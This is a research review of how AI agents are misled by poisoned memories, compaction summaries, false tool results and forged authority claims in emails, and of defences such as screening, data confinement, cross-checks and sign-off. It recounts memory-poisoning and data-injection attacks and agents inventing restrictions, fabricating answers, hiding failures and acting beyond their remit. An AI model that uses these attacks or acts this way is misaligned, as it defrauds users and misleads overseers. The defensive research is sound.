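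An agent's memory can mislead it even without an attacker. In four constructed conversations, Alice really had been an administrator, but her access was later reduced. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated their entries, and the agent wrongly granted no requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old fact with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

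Kwon also measured several remedies, and what they cost when the memory was correct. The starting rates differ because the tests used different requests.

| Remedy | Wrong grants with a false memory | Cost with a correct memory |
|---|---|---|
| Add an "unverified" label to the entry | From 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model | Needless escalation of 0% to 74% of requests |
| Tell the agent not to trust the entry | From 77% to 0% | Needless escalation of every request |
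| Keep hedges when writing the entry | From 45% to 10% | None for remarks that were confident to begin with |
| Let the agent check a reliable directory | 0% on the three models tested | None found |

Instructing the agent to distrust its memory prevented errors only because the agent stopped making decisions. Keeping the hedge takes less effort, since it preserves information that was already there, but it can't help when someone states a falsehood confidently. The directory worked best, though Kwon made sure it was correct. A second source that copied from the same email would add no new evidence.

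These agents mostly treated a claim stored with its source, such as "the supplier's email gave a new account number", like any other claim. Recording the source helps a person who later checks the entry. To protect the payment, the model has to give reported claims less weight, or the application has to enforce a rule such as never changing bank details based on an email. Such a rule only works if software can read the source of each claim and the source is stored where memory rewrites don't change it.

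The scenarios were few and artificial, and a real company is unlikely to let an agent grant access from memory alone. Kwon chose that setting because it makes the agent's reliance on memory easy to see.

### Rules that nobody gave

Agents also write notes to themselves during a task. When the context is nearly full, the application asks the model for a summary, discards most of the history and lets the model continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked whether these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nothing in the task supports.

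Small open models worked on invented tasks with customer records, reports and code. A ledger hidden from the agent recorded what each task actually allowed. In new runs on tasks reserved for testing, two AI readers confirmed a false restriction in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, and a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

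Chu notes that OpenAI has seen something similar in training. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's.

Many of the false restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the study, the agent had already connected the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often by wondering whether approval was needed. The summary then stated that it was required. Kwon was looking for the same loss of doubt, but in records of someone else's remarks rather than the agent's own speculation.

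Chu tested whether these false sentences changed what the agent did next by restoring each task to the moment of the summary and running the next stage four times. Chu then replaced the sentences with harmless filler and repeated the runs. If a false restriction affects the agent's behavior, replacing it should make the agent ask for confirmation less often.

That happened on the development tasks, where runs with a request for confirmation fell from 251 to 151 out of 256. On the tasks kept back for testing, which was the test Chu had specified in advance, they barely fell, from 126 to 119 out of 148 (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new runs found a drop from 121 to 106 out of 156 (p = 0.027), but the result depended on a few kinds of task. Most restrictions in the later tasks had followed a request that the system rejected because the agent had named the wrong target, and the agent still didn't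 know the right target after the restriction was removed. Writing in the true permission, including the target, eliminated most of the requests for confirmation.

False permissions seem to have mattered more. Replacing them with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the results. A later set of 48 runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11. In one case a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary included only the approval. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs with this summary and in none with the filler.

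The agent already had the task and lacked only permission, so a false claim that it had permission was enough to make it act. A defence that searches memory for commands could miss such a claim.

Adding a true statement to a summary doesn't reliably stop agents from acting on a false one. When Chu planted a false approval, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Appending the true permissions reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence reduced it to 1. Correcting a memory may therefore require deleting the false entry rather than adding a true one.

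A change to the system prompt prevented most false restrictions. The original prompt said vaguely that some actions needed approval. Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed it. On the tasks kept back for testing, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents asked for approvals they needed about as often, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205 before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because every approval requirement was written down. In an office with unwritten rules, it could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

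### When an old entry comes back

A memory entry has no effect until the system retrieves it, and most systems retrieve what looks relevant. In *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model chose which memories to show the agent. It picked the false entry in 90% to 98% of related tasks and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false account number may therefore go unnoticed for months and then appear when the clerk pays the supplier.

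A model that rarely saves false entries to memory may still act on them once they are there. Under the strongest attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the false entries meant to change an agent's actions. To test later use, the researchers put such entries into memory themselves, using wording that models had produced when asked directly to save them. Sonnet acted on the false entry in 60% of the related tasks in which it read one. That was the lowest rate among six models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 89%. Once in memory, the text looks like something the agent knows about its user rather than an order from a stranger's document.

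How the application delivers memories also affects how often they do harm. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search for it. Dash and colleagues found that false entries influenced a later session 64.7% of the time on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw, averaged over attack types and counting only entries that the agent had stored. Useful memories presumably also reach the model more reliably on HERMES.

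A stored record of a past task can steer an agent even if it states no rule. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as worked examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one classifies attacks on a network. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

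The correlation could arise just because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Varying what the agents were allowed to store gives better evidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent added to its starting memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
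| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every task made two of the three agents perform worse than adding nothing to memory. If the agents had ignored bad examples, this should have done no harm, so the result fits the idea that they repeated their old mistakes and then stored the repetitions. Camassa and Shiller's models similarly followed examples instead of a clear command from the user when the two conflicted.

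Checking experiences before storing them helps, but the best check in the table requires knowing the right answer, which a working agent rarely does. The language-model judge nearly doubled the health agent's score, but the driving agent scored lower with it than it would have with no new memories. In the version of the study published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues suggest judging an entry by the results of later tasks that use it. This takes no extra work if someone already evaluates those tasks, but a bad entry has to influence some of them before anyone can detect it.

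Facts about the user raise a different problem, because an entry can be accurate and still not belong in the answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. An assistant may have reason to remember that the user said this, but it's poor evidence about the wall. When Xiang and colleagues put such memories, which contained no commands, before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the rate at which it sided with the user's mistaken view rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

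An agent should therefore check that a memory applies before using it. In three of the benchmark's five tasks, memory shouldn't decide the answer, because the question is factual, the memory belongs to another situation, or better evidence contradicts it. For instance, a preference for short emails doesn't justify leaving required details out of a report. The other two tasks require memory, either to pick the user's latest preference over an old one or to tailor advice, so a model can't do well by ignoring memory.

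The first results suggest that models are poor at checking the claims they remember. Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of the factual questions correctly with no memory and 30.6% when it could read the whole earlier conversation. Existing memory benchmarks would mostly fail to detect this problem. In four benchmarks that Xiang and colleagues examined, retrieval failures caused most of the errors, and the agent retrieved the right information but still answered wrongly in only 5.8% to 13.7% of cases. A developer could raise an agent's score on these benchmarks by improving retrieval, while making the agent more dependent on what its users once believed.

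### Whether procedures steer more than facts

A stored procedure might influence an agent more than a stored fact, because it tells the agent what to do next. Dash and colleagues call procedural memory a "higher-impact write target" for this reason. Their results for HERMES allow a rough comparison of the two. If W is the share of planted texts that the agent stores and U is the share of stored entries that affect a later session, the whole attack succeeds in W × U of cases. All figures are percentages.

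| Planted text | Stored (W) | Affected a later session, if stored (U) | Both (W × U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to save something | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Statement presented as fact | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Record of a past task that never happened | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Task that the agent turns into a procedure | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

Once stored, procedures affected later sessions about 20 percentage points more often than facts did. Facts got into memory slightly more often, which narrowed the overall gap to about nine points. Entries that began as orders had the most lasting effect, though HERMES stored fewer of them than of any other kind.

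The comparison can't settle the question. The planted texts had different content and aims, and U combines retrieval with use, so procedures may simply have been retrieved more often when a task matched. Part of what the table calls a fact is also procedural content. One example describes a way of logging in to a network as standard practice, which is a policy, and the judge counted an entry as stored only if it carried the behaviour the attacker wanted. The gap for plain facts could therefore be larger.

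None of these studies directly compares a stored fact with a stored procedure that has the same content. One could do so by storing a false account number for a supplier either as a fact or as a step in a procedure for paying the supplier, making sure the agent reads the entry in both cases, and counting the payments to the false account.

An experiment with game-playing agents at least shows that both kinds of entry can matter. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let coding assistants control a character on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned goal. The application cleared the agent's context every hour, so only its files carried over. One file recorded events, and another held knowledge, including beliefs about the island and useful techniques.

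Afterwards the agents attempted set tasks, such as building a tall tower. Deleting the description of a technique from an agent's knowledge file made it worse at the task that needed that technique, while deleting a false belief it had formed on the island made it better. The agents had written these false beliefs themselves, from their own experience, and they rarely deleted anything.

One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed. Hours later it tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock in its attempt to reach the island's highest point. Agents tend to discover that a procedure is faulty when they follow it and something goes wrong. They can hold a false belief that something is impossible for much longer, because they have no reason to try it.

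## Tool outputs and defences that look for commands

An agent has to believe most of what its tools return, but it shouldn't follow instructions that a third party has put in the results. A defence that looks for instructions doesn't protect the agent from tool outputs that contain false claims but no instructions.

### How agents treat wrong results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of tools used by 14 models. The models searched the web to answer factual questions, had a second model summarise documents, or ran code to do arithmetic. For example, a search for the German chancellor returned pages that named a former chancellor. The table gives average percentages for plausible errors like this one.

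| Tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it on questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Second model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The last column is the better measure of misplaced trust, because a model that searches is supposed to accept unfamiliar facts. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did somewhat better on a subset of the search questions, but they still abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

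Agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result from search or code, and one model wrote most of those warnings. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs in which they went on to report the false number. In 64% to 73% of those runs, they had also written down the right number.

Six models repeated 40.2% of false arithmetic results that came from code they had run, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Perhaps they did the arithmetic themselves when the output came from the user. For web search, the rates were about the same, at 75.4% when the results came from the tool and 77.4% when they came from the user.

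Whether agents check a tool's result depends on how obvious the fault is. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools in nine ways over 2,100 runs with four models. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of all runs, and in 38.3% of those where the tool silently returned incomplete data. In one run, an agent added up the half of a sales table it had received and reported revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. In 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents admitted in 78.1% of runs that they couldn't get the data.

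These models could have known or recomputed many of the answers, but Claude Opus 5 had no way to know the codes in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*. It gave a false code from a tool output in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when the researcher repeated the test four days later. It never adopted a false code from an earlier assistant message. In a third study, where the user announced two records in advance, ordinary text was at least as persuasive as tool output. Opus 5 adopted the false code in all 60 trials when it was in ordinary text and in 57 of 60 when it was in the tool output.

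### A false approval in place of a command

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data can't solve this problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent has to determine whether the approval is real, and recognising that the email contains a request doesn't help it do so.

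They build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A clinic may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. The argument then runs as follows:

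1. Whether an agent should act depends on facts about the situation, such as who is asking and who has approved the action.
2. Anyone who can write to the agent can misstate those facts. If the misstatement were true, the action would be right.
3. The agent can't check some of these statements before it has to decide.
4. An agent that accepts them will therefore carry out some attacks, and an agent that rejects them will refuse some genuine requests.

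In the second step, a claim has the same effect as a command. An agent that has a payment to make and lacks only an approval will pay if it reads "The finance director has approved the new account", even though that sentence contains no instruction. Chu's agents behaved this way when their summaries contained false permissions.

Such claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

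To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, someone in the contracts department sends a draft agreement. One version says company rules have pre-authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The neutral version says an automated reply would be fine.

They first ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, on the emails. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails that claimed authority from the neutral ones, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. This isn't surprising, since neither set of emails contains the kind of command the detectors look for. Even a perfect detector of authority claims couldn't tell from the email alone whether the claim was true.

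They then gave the emails to two agents that could send replies. In the read-only condition, the user asked only for a task such as a summary, so the agent should never have replied. In the other condition, the user asked it to reply where appropriate. SecAlign 70B is a Llama model hardened against injected instructions. The table gives the percentage of emails that each model answered.

| What the user allowed | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
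|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8 | 85.1 |
| Reading only | Claims authority | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Replies | Claims authority | 97.7 | 99.8 |

Under read-only delegation, the authority clause added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models went well beyond what the user had asked, but there is little evidence that a false approval caused this. Even some of the neutral emails invited an automated reply. A third version of the emails that didn't mention the assistant would have shown how often the models reply regardless.

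The effect of hardening is much larger. SecAlign replied 34 to 35 points more often than the ordinary Llama under read-only delegation, and the user's wishes affected it less. On neutral emails, the gap in reply rates between the two delegations shrank from 47.5 points to 14.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed responses only to typical injection patterns, or that it assumed a simpler setting in which no outside action is ever right. Neither idea obviously explains why SecAlign replied more often.

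SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. On 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest, neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them to the user and SecAlign only 54.6%.

These two models are from one family, and newer models can do far better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to fewer than 1% of a sample of the emails claiming authority. After an automated attacker refined the emails, it replied in 96.7% of cases, so the low figure is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

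### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a version of the argument. Suppose an agent sees exactly the same thing in two situations, one where the approval is genuine and one where an attacker invented it. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability p in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

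The proof is sound, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. The "always" in their title depends on a prediction that autonomous agents will keep encountering claims they can't check.

The two errors also rarely cost the same. Let q be the share of these emails that are fraudulent, L the loss from acting on a fraudulent one, and B the cost of refusing a genuine one. The expected loss per email is

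qpL + (1 − q)(1 − p)B

which is lowest at p = 0 if qL is greater than (1 − q)B, and at p = 1 if it is smaller. Suppose one email in 1,000 is fraudulent and a wrongful refusal costs $20. If a fraudulent change of bank account costs $50,000, always acting loses $50 per email on average and always refusing loses about $20, so the agent should refuse. If a false delivery date costs $100, always acting loses 10 cents, and the agent should simply believe the email. The theorem holds in both cases, but it is an obstacle only in the first.

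The theorem may not apply if the agent can check a claim through an independent channel. If the agent looks up the department head's approval in a system that the sender can't write to, the two situations no longer look the same. In a run before the first of the three studies with codes, Claude Opus 5 had a tool that checked assignments against a reliable source. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. However, that run differed from the later ones in other ways too, and the checking tool was always right. The channel must also be independent of the sender, because calling the number in a fraudulent email only reaches the fraudster.

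Asking the user works similarly, if the user knows the answer or can find out. The accounts clerk probably doesn't know whether the supplier has changed banks, but can call someone who does. If asking costs $5 of the clerk's time, it is better than either of the agent's other options for the bank account. For the delivery date, an error would cost far less than $5, so the agent shouldn't ask.

A company could instead limit what any claim can authorise, for example by never letting an email change bank details. The argument still holds, because the agent will refuse genuine changes along with false ones, as the fourth step predicts. But the company has chosen which error to make, and a supplier that really has changed banks can use another process. So the argument is best read as showing a limit on how much an agent can safely do alone based on unchecked messages.

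### Screening and marking tool outputs

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that most current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction. One detector, DataSentinel, contains an instruction and flags any text that overrides it, so a false statement doesn't trigger it. Another method, spotlighting, marks outside text as data, and its developers reported that this cut the success rate of injected commands from over 50% to below 2%. But a forged delivery address is already data, and *MetaPI* (2026) notes that marking a value as data doesn't establish whether it is right.

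Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested commands and false data against the same kinds of defence. Commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while false data succeeded in up to 50.0%. This is among the clearest evidence that a defence can stop commands but miss false data. The false data was disguised as details that an agent has good reason to trust, such as the author of a comment, so an ordinary false sentence in the body of an email might succeed much less often.

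Screening can also make agents less useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that GPT-4o under attack completed 60.9% of users' tasks with no defence, 32.0% with an injection detector and 69.9% when the user's request was repeated. But this loss isn't inevitable. Chang and colleagues built test cases in which 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Two screening defences, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, both reduced this to 7.5%, but agents completed only 40% of tasks with DeBERTa, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. With SecAlign 70B, 17.5% of attacks still succeeded. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there were probably about 40 cases, and a few attacks either way would change the comparison.

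### Confining what a tool can return

A developer can keep free text away from the agent that acts, instead of looking for bad text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split the agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. It passes the acting agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a new command. For example, a shopping agent receives two scores for each product review instead of the review itself.

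| Task | Attack success: before | After | Tasks completed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 45.0 |

The table gives percentages. Confinement didn't reduce performance when a few scores or time slots contained everything the agent needed, but it reduced the number of successful bug fixes by a third, probably because bug reports contain prose explanations that don't fit into fixed fields.

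Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop misinformation. A fake review can still earn a high score. The supplier's email is a worse case, because a numeric field would pass on the fraudulent account number unchanged. Restricting the field to a fixed list of accounts would block that number, but only because the company had already verified the accounts on the list.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests such a barrier, in which one agent reads untrusted text and sends structured summaries to another that can act. No attack succeeded, but 63.7% of the injections left traces in the summaries. Those traces are harmless if the planted text works only when obeyed, but a false claim can do harm just by reaching the second agent.

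CaMeL, another defence, has a model write the whole plan as a program before it sees any tool output, so an injected command can't add steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planner must therefore know in advance what form each result will take, which requires developers to document the output of every tool. The plan also can't easily adapt to what the agent finds. In Chang and colleagues' test, CaMeL let through the fewest attacks (2.5%), but its task success rate was 27.5%. *MetaPI* recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL, but warns that many runs never reached the injection.

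### Checking against other sources

Cross-checking directly targets false claims, and how well it works depends on what the agent finds when it checks. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) had agents analyse small tables. A program left the tables intact but altered the results, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. With a GPT model in three agent frameworks, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

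When the program altered only one result, repeating the task was enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks in one attempt. When Tao and Yin ran each task twice and used the second answer, it succeeded on all of them, in roughly double the time. Telling the model to verify its first answer during the second attempt gave 90%, though human graders working on a small subset rated this method as highly as the plain retry. A further test on 24 tasks showed that retries worked because the second attempt received clean data. The agent was right in all 48 retries with clean data at the second stage and in none with altered data.

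More sources don't help if they all repeat the same error. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents record the evidence and source behind each change of belief, so that a system could detect, for example, that five reports all came from one email.

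Agents also stop checking too early. In *DRNOISE* (2026), research agents had to work out an answer from scattered records, such as which supplier had a valid certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. Adding one document that stated a wrong answer outright cut the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and in one set of runs its average number of searches dropped from 7.1 to 4.5. The true records were still available, and when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all of them along with the false document, it got 91 of 100 tasks right.

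A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67, but that instruction was written for this particular trap. Yang and colleagues' instruction to verify conflicting results had a smaller effect. It cut acceptance of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false code results from 40.2% to 30.4%, with hardly any loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

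Labels and training did little to reduce acceptance of false claims. Marking search results as having low reliability reduced acceptance to 70.3%. For Claude Opus 5, a wrapper that, among other changes, marked the record as unchecked didn't reduce the use of false codes (15 of 24 trials), but the use of correct ones fell from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. Yang and colleagues also trained three models to prefer answers that resisted false search results. The largest improvement reduced acceptance from 83.1% to 78.4%, but accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points. This was a small training run, but it suggests that adding false claims to hardening data won't quickly solve the problem.

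A second program can check the agent's answers. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor compared each answer with the tool outputs, partly in ordinary code, and returned the answer to the agent if the figures didn't match. A stronger model also checked for errors as the agent worked. Together they cut wrong answers stated as fact from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was made up, had rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. But comparing answers with tool outputs can't expose a false figure that came from the tool, since the answer and the output would agree.

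Agents can misjudge what a check has verified. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that compared only the times in some evidence. The locations were inconsistent, but the tool didn't examine them, and Gemini treated the tool's approval as settling the matter.

### Confirming consequential actions

Requiring a person's approval limits the damage whether the agent obeyed a command or believed a lie. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a simple form of this in 100 office scenarios. A colleague's email asked the agent to do one task it was authorised to do, and also to write to someone outside the company, which nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the prompt stated that external messages needed the user's sign-off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never wrote to the outsider,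 and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. The agents still did the authorised work.

The remaining 12% is a reason to enforce the rule in software, where the model can't overlook it. The scenarios didn't measure how many legitimate messages such a rule would delay, or whether busy people would read what they approve. Someone who confirms 50 harmless actions a day may well confirm a fraudulent one without reading it.

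Seeing a user's legitimate requests also helps an agent refuse requests beyond its remit. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of such out-of-remit requests when it had no history of what the user delegated, and 7.0% after seeing some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who can write part of that history could make out-of-remit requests look legitimate.

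The responses compare as follows:

| Response | Injected commands | False claims | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for commands | Stops many | Misses most | From little to about half of tasks under attack |
| Confine data to fixed fields | Stops them | Stops only values outside the permitted set | None in two tasks, a third of bug fixes in another |
| Check another source | Not designed for them | Works if the source is independent and the agent uses it | About twice the time for a second attempt |
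| Require sign-off | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Authorised work unaffected, people's time not measured |

### Instructions that are supposed to arrive as data

Some outside text is meant to be followed, such as a skill file or a bug report that lists the steps to reproduce a fault. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a defence can't strip instructions from such material without breaking the work it is supposed to protect. But exempting skill files from scrutiny would be a mistake, because they were the most effective route for attacks on OpenClaw in Wei and colleagues' tests.

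Most of the defences above work poorly for skill files. A command detector would have to flag every skill file or ignore them all. Fixed fields can't hold a procedure the developer didn't foresee. Cross-checking can confirm a file's factual statements, but a step such as "upload the log to this server" is neither true nor false. To judge such a step, the user needs to know who wrote it and whether the job requires it.

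That is a reason to check where a skill file came from and to limit what the agent can do while following it. A user could approve the file when installing it, and the application could refuse to load it if anyone had changed it since. The application could also restrict the agent's access. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a design in which the operating system's kernel gives an agent access only to the functions its task needs. An agent formatting a report would then be unable to send email, even if the skill file contained an instruction to do so. But an agent paying suppliers needs to make payments, so this restriction would not block a false step about where to send them unless something outside the file determined which accounts the agent could pay.
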